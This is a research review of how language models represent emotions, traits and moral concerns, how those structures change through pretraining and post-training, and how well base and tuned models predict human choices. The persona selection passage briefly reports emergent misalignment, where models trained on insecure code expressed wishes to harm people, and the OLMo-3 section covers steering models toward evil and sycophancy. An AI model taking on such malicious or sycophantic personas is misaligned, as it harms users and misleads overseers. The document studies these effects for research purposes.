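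The results also depend on the cleaning step. Without it, the valence correlation in the embedding tables was only .03 to .07 in the 2B and 9B models, but .38 in both 27B models. Cleaning lowered the arousal correlations from .19–.33 to .12–.18, so the cleaned figures may understate how much information about arousal the tables contain.

Hollowell's conclusion that the network "has to build arousal for itself" goes further than the evidence, because the test looked for arousal only on the second component. Hollowell notes that earlier researchers could predict human arousal ratings from static word vectors even though arousal was not among the vectors' leading components. The embedding table may well already contain some information about arousal on a smaller component. The safer conclusion is that Gemma's layers turn arousal into one of the main differences among the emotions.

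Word statistics may also explain why different models agree so closely. Hollowell used a rotation and a single change of scale to map one Gemma model's emotion directions onto another's, leaving a fifth of the emotions out of the fit each time. When the directions came from the embedding tables, every left-out emotion landed closer to its counterpart in the other model than to any of the other 170 emotions, in all 30 ordered pairs of models.

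In a harder test, the two sets of directions came from stories about different topics. The maps still worked, but a simple comparison of the words in the stories did about as well, matching about 88 percent of the emotions correctly. Removing single-word emotion names made no difference. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond shared vocabulary, particularly when the models have processed the same stories.

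### Osgood's dimensions in token embeddings

Evidence from single words supports the suspicion that embedding tables contain something like arousal. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) looked for Osgood's three dimensions of meaning: evaluation, potency (strong or weak) and activity. They used a survey in which 1,750 U.S. respondents rated 301 words on 28 scales, such as "kind" to "cruel" and "foolish" to "wise". About 24 respondents rated each word on each scale.

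For each scale, the researchers subtracted the token vectors within ten pairs of opposites and averaged the differences to get a direction. They measured the cosine similarity between each of the 301 words and each scale's direction. These similarities correlated with the human ratings at .3 to .7, depending on the scale.

They also compared how the scales correlate with each other. For example, people who rate a word as soft also tend to rate it as kind. In Gemma 3 12B, the table of correlations between scales matched the human table at .82. When they used the model's whole vocabulary instead of the 301 words, the match was still .73.

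Three components explained 40 to 55 percent of the variance in the Gemma models, compared with about 11 percent if the 28 scales were unrelated. The first was clearly evaluation. The second was only loosely related to potency and ran from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery", so the researchers call it "vibrancy". The third was roughly activity, with "calm" at one end and "rapid" and "danger" at the other. It is close to arousal, since the "excited" to "calm" scale was among those that contributed most to it.

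Kozlowski and colleagues' result does not contradict Hollowell's. Individual words can differ along an activity axis even if that axis has little effect on the average of a whole story, where most words are about something else. The two studies also used different models. Kozlowski and colleagues' models were post-trained, so their result can't establish that pretraining alone produced the dimensions. Repeating the analysis on base models would require only their embedding tables.

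The word-level structure found in fixed vectors can also influence what a model writes. When Kozlowski and colleagues moved a word's starting vector toward "beautiful", the model tended to rate the word as kinder too. These side effects were larger between scales whose directions had higher cosine similarity.

### Changing only a number

To get beyond fixed vectors, researchers can keep the words nearly constant while changing the meaning of the whole message. Sofroniew and colleagues varied only a number in messages such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". They measured activation along the emotion directions at the last token before Claude's reply and found that it changed with how serious the situation was.

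Averaged word vectors can't reproduce this kind of judgment. If a text has n words, replacing "1000" with "8000" changes its average by

(v_8000 − v_1000) / n

This expression does not include the other words in the text, so the change would be the same for milligrams of a painkiller as for steps on a morning walk, provided the texts were equally long. To respond with alarm to only one of them, a model has to combine the number with the words around it.

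The results by layer support this explanation. In the version where the user feels great after taking Tylenol, Claude's early layers showed no clear systematic difference between the two doses at the digit that differed. The rise along the "terrified" direction appeared only in later layers and peaked just before the reply.

Sofroniew and colleagues found the same progression in other tests. In one, a user says that a ten-year marriage has been "really good" or "really hard" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. The early layers responded almost identically to the party description in both versions, while the late layers differed along the "happy" direction. In another test, the early layers responded similarly to an emotion word whether the user was "feeling" or "not feeling" that emotion. By the late layers, activation for the negated version had fallen to near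 zero.

These experiments rule out fixed word vectors as a full explanation of the emotion directions in Claude, but they don't rule out text statistics. "8000 mg" and "Tylenol" probably appear together most often in warnings about overdoses, and a model could learn to associate that combination with fear. But this would be learning from context, which is probably also how a text-trained model would learn that the dose is dangerous.

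The experiments also don't show that a base model makes the same distinctions, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 is post-trained. A researcher could easily test a base model by putting the two doses in a short story. Nor do the experiments explain how the directions are arranged, since they only test when a direction becomes active. A model could use context to recognize fear in a message and still place "fear" next to "anxiety" because of how people use those words.

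### Scrambling the context

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) directly tested the arrangement of concepts in base models. They put about 300 words into six prompts, such as "Thinking of the feelings and associations evoked by [word]", and compared the resulting similarities among the words across 23 models. As controls, they shuffled the prompt words that came before the concept word, and compared the models with Word2Vec and GloVe.

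The language models agreed with one another more on the real prompts than on scrambled prompts, and more than they agreed with either set of word vectors. This was true at every depth, and the gap between real and scrambled prompts widened in deeper layers. Context therefore contributes to the geometry that the models share.

The controls used by Hu and colleagues exclude only fixed word vectors and jumbled context, so statistics about longer phrases could still explain the agreement. Their conclusion that it can't be reduced to co-occurrence statistics is therefore too strong. Scrambled prompts are also unlike normal text, so models may disagree about them partly because they handle nonsense differently. Language models are also more similar to one another than to Word2Vec in architecture and training data.

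More importantly for psychological claims, the study used general vocabulary and measured agreement between models, so it did not test whether real context brings models' representations of emotions, traits or moral concerns closer to human data. For emotion, a researcher could shuffle the words within each of Hollowell's stories, extract the directions again and see whether they match human ratings less well. If the match fell to its embedding-table level for arousal but stayed high for valence, that would be good evidence that only arousal depends on how words combine.

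### Which structures exceed the baseline

For emotion, the language models' advantage over word vectors depends on the measure. Claude clearly handles a changed dose or a negation better than averaged word vectors can. Arousal as a leading axis also exceeds the word-level baseline in Gemma, by a wide margin in the base 27B model. Valence exceeds it moderately, since about two-thirds of the final correlation in that model is present before any layer runs. The broad similarities among emotions barely exceed it. For pain, language models have a real but mostly modest advantage over word vectors, apart from the contrast with intense positive experiences.

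No one has tested personality structure as directly. Kozlowski and colleagues come closest, with scales such as "kind" to "cruel", but their survey respondents rated words, not people. Bouguettaya and Stuart's negative result used vectors from a language model, so it isn't a static baseline either. A simple test could use Geng and colleagues' 385 traits. A researcher could subtract the static vectors for the two ends of each scale, build a table of similarities and correlate it with the human table. If word vectors came close to the .635 that Qwen achieved on 220 of these traits without character names, Qwen's result would not be evidence of a structure beyond word meaning.

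Moral foundations have apparently never been tested against static vectors, although both main studies attribute their results to statistics of language. They need this test most. Reblitz-Richardson's sentences passed a keyword scan, but the emotion stories show how much information remains after particular words are banned. The separation that Yu and colleagues found on Reddit was also weak. In the median base model, a post about authority outscored a comparison post only 61 percent of the time, while Barenholtz's word vectors reached about 80 percent for emotions in Reddit comments. The tasks differ, because the moral directions came from vignettes and the emotion directions came from other Reddit comments, but word vectors might still do as well as the base models on the moral posts. Without that test, we can't conclude that the moral structure is more than lexical.

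## Following a structure through pretraining and post-training

Comparisons with word vectors can show whether a structure goes beyond word meaning. To find out when a language model acquires the structure and whether it lasts, researchers need to compare the model at different points in training. They can use checkpoints, copies of the model's parameters saved during pretraining. If a structure is already there after 1 percent of pretraining, later training did not create it. Researchers can also compare a base model with the assistant built from it. If both have the structure, it did not originate in post-training. Any difference between them comes from post-training, provided the researchers used the same texts, layer and procedure for both.

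Comparing models from different families can't isolate the effect of post-training, because families also differ in training text, size and architecture. These differences can matter more than post-training. The emotion tables Jeong compared correlated at .74 to .92 across five families, and at .918 to .985 between a base model and its own post-trained version.

Researchers can also run more direct tests when they stay within one model. Training changes a model's parameters gradually, so they can compare a direction from an early checkpoint with one from a later checkpoint, or add the early direction to the finished assistant's activations. The cosine between directions from two model families is meaningless, because the numbers in one family's activations have no fixed correspondence to those in the other's.

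### Four traits in OLMo-3

Moskvoretskii and colleagues did both with OLMo-3 7B, using 17 checkpoints from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens. They studied four traits: evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humor. At each checkpoint, the model continued 20 situations involving a character called Alex, with five descriptions giving Alex the trait and five giving him its opposite. GPT-4.1 mini scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for fit with the description and for coherence. The researchers kept continuations that scored above 50 on both, and computed a direction for each trait as the difference between the average activations for the trait and for its opposite. They then added this direction to the same checkpoint's activations while it continued 20 new, neutral situations.

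The method first worked after about 0.22 percent of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. Before that, the model could not write coherent text that showed the traits, so there was no text to compute a direction from. The directions had therefore formed by the 0.22 percent point, and may have formed earlier. OLMo-3's midtraining comes long after this, so the instruction data added there can't be their source.

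The traits developed at different rates. Steering toward evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, whereas steering toward humor barely worked even at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest this is because evil is common online and simple to express, while humor takes more skill with language. They did not measure how often either appears in the training text, so this explanation is a guess.

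Two controls make it unlikely that steering strongly in just any direction would have had these effects. One control was a random direction. For the other, the researchers randomly reassigned the "trait" and "opposite" labels of the continuations and recomputed the difference. The real directions changed the trait scores 3 to 10 times as much as either control. The effects were still modest for some traits. In the final base model, for example, steering raised the average evil score from 1.5 to about 13 in situations like those used to build the direction, so most continuations probably stayed harmless.

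The published examples are also a reason for some caution about what the early directions represent. After 21 billion tokens, the steered model wrote that Alex could get rid of business competitors only by killing them, which is clearly evil. The sycophancy example is less clear. Alex's manager asks whether a new process is an improvement when it clearly isn't. Without steering, Alex says it is probably a good thing. With steering, the text drifts to Alex's clients, who are happy and love Alex. The steered version scored 79 for sycophancy, although the unsteered one is arguably closer to flattery. People agreed with GPT-4.1 mini's scores in 91 percent of comparisons, but each comparison was easy because it paired a very low score with a very high one.

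### How much the directions change during pretraining

The earliest usable directions had a cosine similarity of only about .3 with the final ones. If both have length 1, this means

v_early = .3 v_final + .95 w

where w is at right angles to the final direction. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine close to 0, so .3 is far more than chance. But only .3² = 9 percent of the early direction's squared length lies along the final one.

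Some of the rest may be noise, since few continuations passed the filter at early checkpoints, and some probably reflects a change in how the model portrays a trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the evil continuations into four types and found that sadism, or harm for pleasure, became more common early in pretraining. Indirectness, one of three forms of sycophancy they tracked, declined throughout. When they repeated the study with Apertus-8B, a model trained on different data, sadism also grew but indirectness did not decline.

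Their conclusion that "the same direction persists" from early pretraining to the finished assistant is too strong, because quite different directions can steer the same trait. When they extracted the evil direction separately from descriptions of Alex, dialogues and stories, the three versions had cosines below .5 with one another, yet all three made the model's text more evil. Successful steering therefore shows that an early direction overlaps with something the later model uses, but not that the two are the same.

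The study also provides little evidence about how traits are related, the subject of the Big Five and similar theories. The evil and impolite directions changed in parallel, which may mean that the model represents the traits as related. But four traits make only six pairs, and the researchers did not compare the similarities between directions with human data. Reblitz-Richardson's analysis of OLMo-2 1B checkpoints comes closer to showing when a structure forms, because it tracks how similar six moral directions are to one another. Running Hollowell's emotion procedure on the OLMo-3 checkpoints could do the same for valence and arousal.

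### Early directions in the finished assistant

OLMo-3's post-training has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it trains on pairs of responses and learns to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Moskvoretskii and colleagues added directions from the pretraining checkpoints to the model after each stage.

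Directions found early in pretraining still steered the finished assistant, and those found later generally worked better. Later training had therefore not removed what these directions act on, even for traits the developers would not want the assistant to show.

The effect of steering changed between training stages. Steering toward impoliteness had less effect after SFT, perhaps because the example responses are polite. The effect for evil and sycophancy fell only after DPO, which trained the model on preferences against harmful answers. Reinforcement learning reduced the effects only slightly further. Steering toward evil seemed to work better after SFT than before it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute this to directions being easier to extract from tuned models, but that can't be the reason in this test, because every direction came from the base model.

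The base model continued sentences about Alex, while the tuned versions answered in their usual chat format, so the change in format, rather than training, may explain a difference between the base model and the SFT version. The drop from SFT to DPO is better evidence because both versions used the chat format. The test measures how far a push changes the model's answers, not how often the assistant is evil or sycophantic on its own.

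The results for Apertus-8B were more mixed. Its earliest available checkpoint, at 1.4 percent of pretraining, already had usable directions, and post-training generally weakened their effects less than in OLMo-3. But evil directions from checkpoints before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant. Early directions therefore do not always remain usable, and with only two models studied, it is unclear which result is more typical.

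### Gemma 2 before and after tuning

For emotion, the most careful comparison of base and post-trained models is Hollowell's study of Gemma 2 in three sizes. Hollowell extracted the emotion directions from each model separately rather than assuming that a base model and its tuned version share them.

Hollowell also preregistered the main tests, specifying before data collection what to measure, which changes to expect and how large a change had to be to count. Hollowell predicted that tuning would raise the correlations with both human valence and arousal.

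| Model | Valence, base | Valence, tuned | Change | Arousal, base | Arousal, tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | .71 | .76 | +.05 | .50 | .36 | −.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .72 | .78 | +.06 | .58 | .55 | −.02 |
| Gemma 2 27B | .72 | .77 | +.05 | .67 | .58 | −.09 |

Valence rose at every size, as predicted, but arousal fell at every size. Since all the changes were smaller than the preregistered threshold of .15, Hollowell did not count any of them as an effect of tuning.

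The threshold makes this weak evidence that nothing changed. Hollowell derived it from the Fisher transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), whose standard error hardly depends on the size of the correlation r. With 45 rated emotions, the difference between two independent values of z has a standard error of √(2/42) = .22. For correlations near .6, this corresponds to a difference in r of about .22 × (1 − .6²) = .14, which Hollowell rounded up to .15.

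But the two correlations are not independent, because they use the same 45 emotions. If the model's position for "bored" differs from the human rating before tuning, it will probably differ after tuning too, so much of this error cancels when one correlation is subtracted from the other. Hollowell calculates that the threshold is 6 to 15 times as strict as one that accounts for this. In an analysis that was not preregistered, Hollowell repeatedly resampled the emotions and found that the average changes in valence and arousal both differed reliably from zero. Tuning therefore seems to have made small but consistent changes.

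The arousal result for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, also depends on the choice of layer. Hollowell used layer 17, rounding down from 17.33, which is two-thirds of the way through the model's 26 layers. At layer 18, the base model's arousal correlation is .66 instead of .50, and the published differences between model sizes imply about .46 for the tuned version. The fall from base to tuned would then be about .20, which exceeds the threshold.

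Apart from these shifts, the emotions stayed almost exactly where they were. The similarity tables of base and tuned models agreed above .99, only slightly less than tables built from different random samples of one model's own stories. One preregistered measure changed by more than its threshold, and tuning appeared to make the geometry steadier across the second half of the network. Hollowell traced this to the last layer of base Gemma 2 27B, where the geometry differs from that of the layers before it, and found that the effect disappeared when that layer was excluded.

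A few emotions shifted more than the rest between the base and tuned models. Hollowell measured the shifts by overlaying the models' maps of valence and arousal. At every model size, "regretful" was among the five emotions that moved furthest, "guilty" among the top six and "remorseful" among the top thirteen. The rankings for the 2B and 27B models correlated at .81, so the pattern is unlikely to be noise. One possible explanation is that training an assistant to apologize changes how it represents guilt. Hollowell tested whether self-conscious moral emotions in general moved further and found no detectable effect, but the test included only seven such emotions and could have missed a large effect.

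Hollowell gave all the models, including the tuned ones, the stories as plain text rather than in a chat format. If tuning mainly affects how a model represents emotion while it acts as the assistant, this study would miss most of the change.

### Two studies that found larger changes

In Jeong's study, the similarity tables of the base and tuned models correlated at .918 or higher in five of six model families, but at only .190 for Gemma-3 1B. Jeong suggests that post-training reorganizes emotion geometry only in models whose geometry is still immature after pretraining.

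However, the base model's table may be unreliable. Its activations for 20 unrelated neutral sentences were almost parallel, with an average cosine of .997, and its calculations became numerically unstable from about layer 12 of 26. Its table correlated with those of all the other models at about .2, as expected if it were mostly noise. Jeong acknowledges both problems and presents the explanation as a hypothesis based on a single model. Removing the few dominant components from the activations before computing similarities might recover a more normal emotion geometry, but Jeong did not try this. Hollowell's cleaning step does something similar.

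Small size alone is not a convincing explanation either, because Qwen 2.5 1.5B and SmolLM2 1.7B changed little in Jeong's study, as did Gemma 2 2B in Hollowell's. A cutoff between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters is possible, but testing it would require several reliable models below that size.

*Whether, Not Which* reports a different kind of disagreement. It used texts with explicit emotion words and 96 vignettes without them, such as one about a table set for two beside a small urn. Tuning barely changed how well probes told eight emotions apart in the vignettes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score went from .988 to .981 in Llama 3 8B and from .989 to .987 in Gemma 2 9B. But tuning seemed to change how the texts clustered. The table gives silhouette scores, which are higher when texts are better separated by emotion, and the layers where probes did best on the texts with emotion words.

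| Model | Best layer, base | Best layer, tuned | Silhouette, base | Silhouette, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12 | 11 | .042 | .040 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 32 | .044 | .091 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33 | 22 | .089 | .038 |

The study concludes that tuning reorganizes emotion representations in Llama 3 8B, and that its effect may depend on the model family. Layer depth may explain the results more simply. The study measured clustering at each model's "peak probing layer", and if these are the layers in the table, it compared quite different depths in the two larger pairs. In both pairs, the higher score came from the much later layer, while in Llama 3.2 1B the layers and scores were both nearly the same. Measuring both versions at the same layers would show how much of the change is due to tuning. All the scores are also low, and the study describes this analysis as exploratory.

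Even if the changes are real, they don't contradict Hollowell, who studied the same pair of Gemma 2 9B models. Hollowell averaged over 1,200 stories for each emotion, which removed most of the variation among individual stories that a silhouette score depends on. If tuning made the representations of texts about grief more scattered without moving their average, the silhouette score would fall but Hollowell's directions would stay the same. *Whether, Not Which* also asked the models to name the emotion and measured activations just before the answer, where tuning could affect both how a model represents the text and how it prepares its response.

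The choice of measure can explain the disagreement over Gemma 2 9B, and problems with the model's activations may explain the result for Gemma-3 1B. In the models with reliable measurements, the average arrangement of emotions changes little with tuning. It is still unclear whether tuning makes individual texts easier or harder to group by emotion.

### When the geometry stays but its use changes

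A model's emotion geometry can stay the same while its activity along the directions changes. Suppose tuning adds the same vector b to every activation at a layer. The average for each emotion, μ_e, becomes μ_e + b. The average over all emotions, μ, becomes μ + b, so the direction v_e = μ_e − μ does not change. But a text with activation h now has a score of

(h + b) · v_e = h · v_e + b · v_e

on that direction. If b points partly toward "calm" and away from "desperate", every text will score higher on the first and lower on the second, although the relations among the emotions are exactly as before.

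Sofroniew and colleagues looked for changes of this kind in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by measuring the activations of its base and post-trained versions along the same fixed set of directions. According to Hollowell, they found that post-training changed the activations more in the middle-to-late layers than in the early ones. The emotions that changed most in early layers were also mostly different from those that changed most in late layers. Their test can show which emotions become more or less active, but not whether the directions themselves have changed.

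Hollowell ran a similar test on Gemma 2 with 500 neutral dialogues. The separation between early and late layers appeared at all three model sizes, but the changes in activation did not grow steadily with depth. In the 27B model, tuning lowered activation most for emotions such as "nostalgic", "regretful" and "guilty", and raised it most for emotions including "resigned", "docile", "patient" and "nervous".

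There is no good evidence so far that post-training moves all assistants toward the same emotions. The changes in the 27B Gemma model correlated at only .23 with those in the 2B model and .17 with those in the 9B model, and were at most weakly related to the changes in Claude. Hollowell used different prompts and token positions from Sofroniew and colleagues, which may explain part of the mismatch with Claude but not the differences among the Gemma models.

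OLMo-3 shows the same distinction for traits. Steering along the evil direction still changes what the finished assistant writes, but DPO makes the change smaller. Researchers who say post-training "removed" a trait therefore need to specify whether it disappeared from the model's activations or only from its usual behavior.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes an explanation for why so much survives post-training. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, because predicting a novel or a forum discussion requires some model of the people in it. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. Marks and colleagues credit several earlier writers with the idea.

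On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. If the model trains on a response y to a prompt x, it should move toward characters who would plausibly give that response. One way to write this is

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character | x)

This accounts for emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code also expressed a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly puts security flaws in code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious character more probable. When the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it no longer implies malice, and the models do not become broadly misaligned. A theory in which the model only learns the trained behavior would not predict this difference.

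If the persona selection model applies to psychological structures, base models should already represent emotions and traits, and directions found in a base model should still work in the assistant built from it. Post-training should mainly change which traits and emotions are active, leaving their arrangement largely intact.

The early trait directions in OLMo-3 fit the first two predictions. The stability of emotion geometry in Gemma 2 and Jeong's other five model families fits the third, as does the finding that tuned models' cognitive biases depend more on the base model than on the instruction data. The changes in moral directions after tuning, which were substantial in some models, fit less well. The evil directions in Apertus conflict more clearly with the predictions, since those extracted during most of its pretraining hardly affected the finished assistant.

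The stability of emotion geometry is weaker support than it may seem, because other theories predict it too. A tuned model still has to understand stories about frightened and joyful people, so any training that preserves its command of language should leave most of the geometry in place. That would hold even if the Assistant were entirely new and not a character from pretraining.

Steering the assistant is a better test because it shows whether the assistant's behavior depends on representations that the model also uses for other characters. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment on features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm, all of which are active when people show those traits in ordinary text. When researchers added these features to an assistant's activations, the assistant behaved the same way. The early OLMo-3 directions are similar evidence, with the advantage that they predate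 any post-training.

Marks and colleagues say it would count against their account if assistants behaved in ways extremely unlike any real person, fictional character or other persona, or if the Assistant were "learned from scratch", with representations unrelated to those of characters in the training text. They admit that it is often hard to tell whether a particular behavior supports their account. Pretraining text contains so many characters that almost any behavior resembles one of them. For example, most base models rarely gave in to a user's mistaken suggestion, while their tuned versions often did. This could be a new tendency, but a defender of the account could argue that post-training selected a deferential character.

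A stricter test would start from the assistant instead of the base model. Researchers could extract the directions that best distinguish the assistant's responses from those of other characters, then search for similar directions in the base model's activations on ordinary text. If people or fictional characters in that text activated the same directions, and steering along them made the base model write such characters, that would support the view that post-training selected them from what the base model had already learned. If an important part of the assistant's behavior depended on a direction with no counterpart in the base model, post-training must have built it.

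## Testing base and post-trained models against human choices

A model can keep its emotion geometry through post-training and still become worse at predicting what people do. Researchers can test such predictions directly because psychologists have published experimental records that include every choice each participant made.

### Scoring the probability of each choice

To run the test, a researcher writes out one participant's session as text, starting with the instructions and then listing each problem and the person's response in order. In one transcript, the participant sees items such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and presses one key if the word exists and another if it doesn't. The researcher gives the model the transcript up to each response and records the probability it assigns to what the person did next.

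The usual score is the average negative log-likelihood (NLL), the same penalty as in pretraining but counted only at the N human responses:

NLL = −(1/N) Σ_i ln P(response i | transcript so far)

Suppose 70 percent of people choose 3 points for certain over an 80 percent chance of 4 points. The table shows how three models would score, with lower scores being better.

| Probability the model gives to the sure 3 points | NLL when a person takes them | NLL when a person gambles | Average NLL |
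|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | .69 | .69 | .69 |
| .70 | .36 | 1.20 | .61 |
| .95 | .05 | 3.00 | .93 |

The second and third models both identify the more popular choice, so they are equally accurate. But the third gives a probability of only .05 to the option that 30 percent of people choose, so its score is worse than guessing. NLL therefore penalizes a model for being too certain as well as for favoring the wrong option.

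### Psych-201

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, applied this test to Psych-201, a collection of transcripts that researchers contributed after a public call. Psych-201 contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments, on subjects including memory, word meaning, gambling and moral dilemmas. They compared base and post-trained models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families.

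The base model predicted people better than its post-trained version in almost every comparison. Binz and colleagues report the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two models' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores across responses. The average gap was .11 for instruction tuning, .14 for training in step-by-step reasoning and .07 for training to process images.

These effects are small but notable for their consistency across models. By convention, even a d of .2 counts as small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a d of .14 would mean that a random response scored worse under the post-trained model than another random response did under the base model about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference.

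The gap was larger in newer Qwen models. For instruction tuning, it was .02 in Qwen2, .04 in Qwen2.5, .13 in Qwen3 and .16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving. These are all one company's models, so the trend may not hold for others.

Binz and colleagues gave every model the transcripts as plain text, because the post-trained models did even worse in their usual chat format. The chat format therefore does not explain the gap between the base and post-trained models.

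A more serious possibility is that post-trained models are only too certain, like the third model in the table. If post-training only made a model more certain, its most probable option would stay the same and would match the person's actual choice as often as before. Binz and colleagues tested this on experiments with a fixed set of options and found that the post-trained models were also less accurate. Excess certainty therefore can't be the whole explanation, but this test doesn't show how much of the gap it causes. To find out, researchers could make each post-trained model's probabilities less extreme by the amount that best fits some of the human data, then compare the models again on the rest.

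Binz and colleagues also tested whether a model predicts a person's choices better when it is given information about them. Before each transcript, they added a short interview with details such as the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and clinical diagnosis. These details added almost nothing (d ranged from −.02 to .02), even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. One reason may be that the transcript already contains the person's earlier choices, which probably reveal more than their age does. Personal details might help more with the first response, when the transcript doesn't yet contain any choices.

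### Games and lotteries

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) found more dramatic results in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, which compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models. Their main test used 10,050 decisions people made in games with several rounds. In one, a bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value over time, and the human player accepts or rejects each offer. The others were a price negotiation, a persuasion game in which a seller may lie about a product's quality, and repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes.

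For each game, the researchers correlated each model's probabilities with people's decisions and recorded which model in the pair had the higher correlation. They did the same for 2,416 games that people played only once and 1,001 choices between two lotteries.

| Task | Pairs where the base model did better | Pairs where the post-trained model did better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
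| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated classic games | 81 | 13 |
| All games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models were ahead by nearly 10 to 1 in the games with several rounds. That ratio depends partly on which pairs of models the researchers counted. They dropped a pair from a game if either model gave less than 80 percent of its probability to the allowed answers, or if both models' correlations were below .3. With no exclusions, base models still lead 380 to 100. The published p-value, below 10⁻⁴⁰, is too small because its calculation assumes the comparisons are independent, although the models come from only 23 families and were tested on the same decisions.

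The count of wins doesn't show the size of the differences, some of which were considerable. In bargaining, the correlation with people's decisions was .39 for base Llama 3.1 70B and −.27 for its post-trained version. The post-trained model tended to give acceptance a higher probability for offers that people rejected than for offers they accepted.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the prompt explained the base models' lead. They had originally given base models plain text and post-trained models their chat format. Base models were still ahead by 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat format. In another version, the prompt explicitly asked what a participant had decided, since a post-trained model might otherwise give its own choice instead of predicting someone else's. Base models still did better in 105 of 108 comparisons with this prompt.

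Which model did better depended on the players' history. In the first round of bargaining, the post-trained model did better in 61 pairs and the base model in 32. From the second round onward, the base model did better in 82 pairs and the post-trained model in 4. Negotiation and persuasion showed the same reversal, though the post-trained models' lead in the first round was smaller.

### Whether a pull toward rational choice explains both studies

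Shapira and colleagues propose that post-training shifts a model's predictions toward how people should act and away from how they do act. This makes the predictions more accurate in a simple game played once, where people often choose roughly as a rational player would, but less accurate over several rounds, where people bluff, retaliate and respond to how the other player has treated them.

The one-shot games provide direct evidence of such a pull. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The equilibrium predictions correlated at .62 with people's choices, and on average at .41 with the post-trained models' predictions and .28 with the base models' predictions.

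However, the proposal combines two standards that can conflict. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, the rational move is to betray the other player, while the people who rate a model's answers may prefer cooperation. Shapira and colleagues measured the shift toward equilibrium only in one-shot games, so it is unclear whether post-trained models expect people to be too rational or too cooperative in longer games.

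Psych-201 partly supports the proposal. Reasoning was one of the two domains with the largest gaps between base and post-trained models. People often use mental shortcuts in reasoning tasks, but post-training rewards correct answers, so a shift toward rational answers would make models worse at predicting people's choices.

Psycholinguistics, the other domain with the largest gaps, fits that explanation less well. Some of its tasks ask people to judge how similar two words are or to say what a word brings to mind, and these questions have no rational answer. Binz and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that pretraining teaches a model to predict human language and post-training gives it a different goal.

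The findings on gambling are harder to reconcile. Binz and colleagues found that post-training reduced the fit in every domain, including risky choice, while Shapira and colleagues found that post-trained models predicted lottery choices better. The difference in scoring may explain this, because a model can be far too certain and still correlate well with human choices. Suppose 55, 60 and 65 percent of people choose the first lottery in three problems, and a model gives that lottery probabilities of .05, .50 and .95. Its correlation with the human rates is 1, but its average NLL is 1.15, far worse than the .69 it would get by predicting .50 every time. Post-trained models could therefore do better on lotteries by correlation and worse by NLL. Scoring the predictions from Shapira and colleagues' study with NLL would test this.

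*SimBench* (2025), which compares models with the distribution of people's answers to each question, also shows the role of certainty. Instruction tuning improved predictions where people mostly agreed, but the benefit shrank as disagreement grew. It disappeared at a normalized entropy of about .8, on a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (an even split). For a question with two options, .8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. A model that is too certain will do worst where people are most divided, whether or not the popular answer is rational.

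Base models may also be better at picking up a particular person's habits from earlier choices. This could explain why they start to predict people's choices better than post-trained models after the first round of a game, even if post-training doesn't make models expect more rational play. It could also contribute to the gap in Psych-201, where the model usually reads a long series of the person's responses. If so, the gap should be small at the first response in each transcript and grow over later responses. Researchers could check this with the existing data.

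The pull toward rational choice is therefore probably real, but it can't explain all the results. Excess certainty and weaker use of a person's history are also plausible causes, and neither study measures how much each contributes.

### Centaur and training on human choices

Later training can also make a model better at predicting people. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained further on human choices. The data came from Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 has about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The researchers left the original parameters unchanged and trained only a set of added ones, equal to 0.15 percent of the total. They penalized the model only for errors in predicting the human responses, not the instructions.

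For participants whose data were not used in training, the average NLL fell from .58 in base Llama to .44 in Centaur, which is like raising the probability of each actual choice from about 56 to 64 percent. Without any training on the data, base Llama was nearly as good as the models psychologists had designed for particular types of experiment, which averaged .56.

Centaur also did better on experiments outside its training data. In a game with three options, the NLL fell from .62 to .42, although the closest experiments in Psych-101 had only two. On a test of logical reasoning, a domain that Psych-101 excludes, it fell from 1.92 to 1.65. In a task that required a long sequence of decisions, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

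The later Psych-201 study tested Centaur on tasks not in Psych-101 and found that it improved on its base model by an average of d = .28, twice the average loss from reasoning training.

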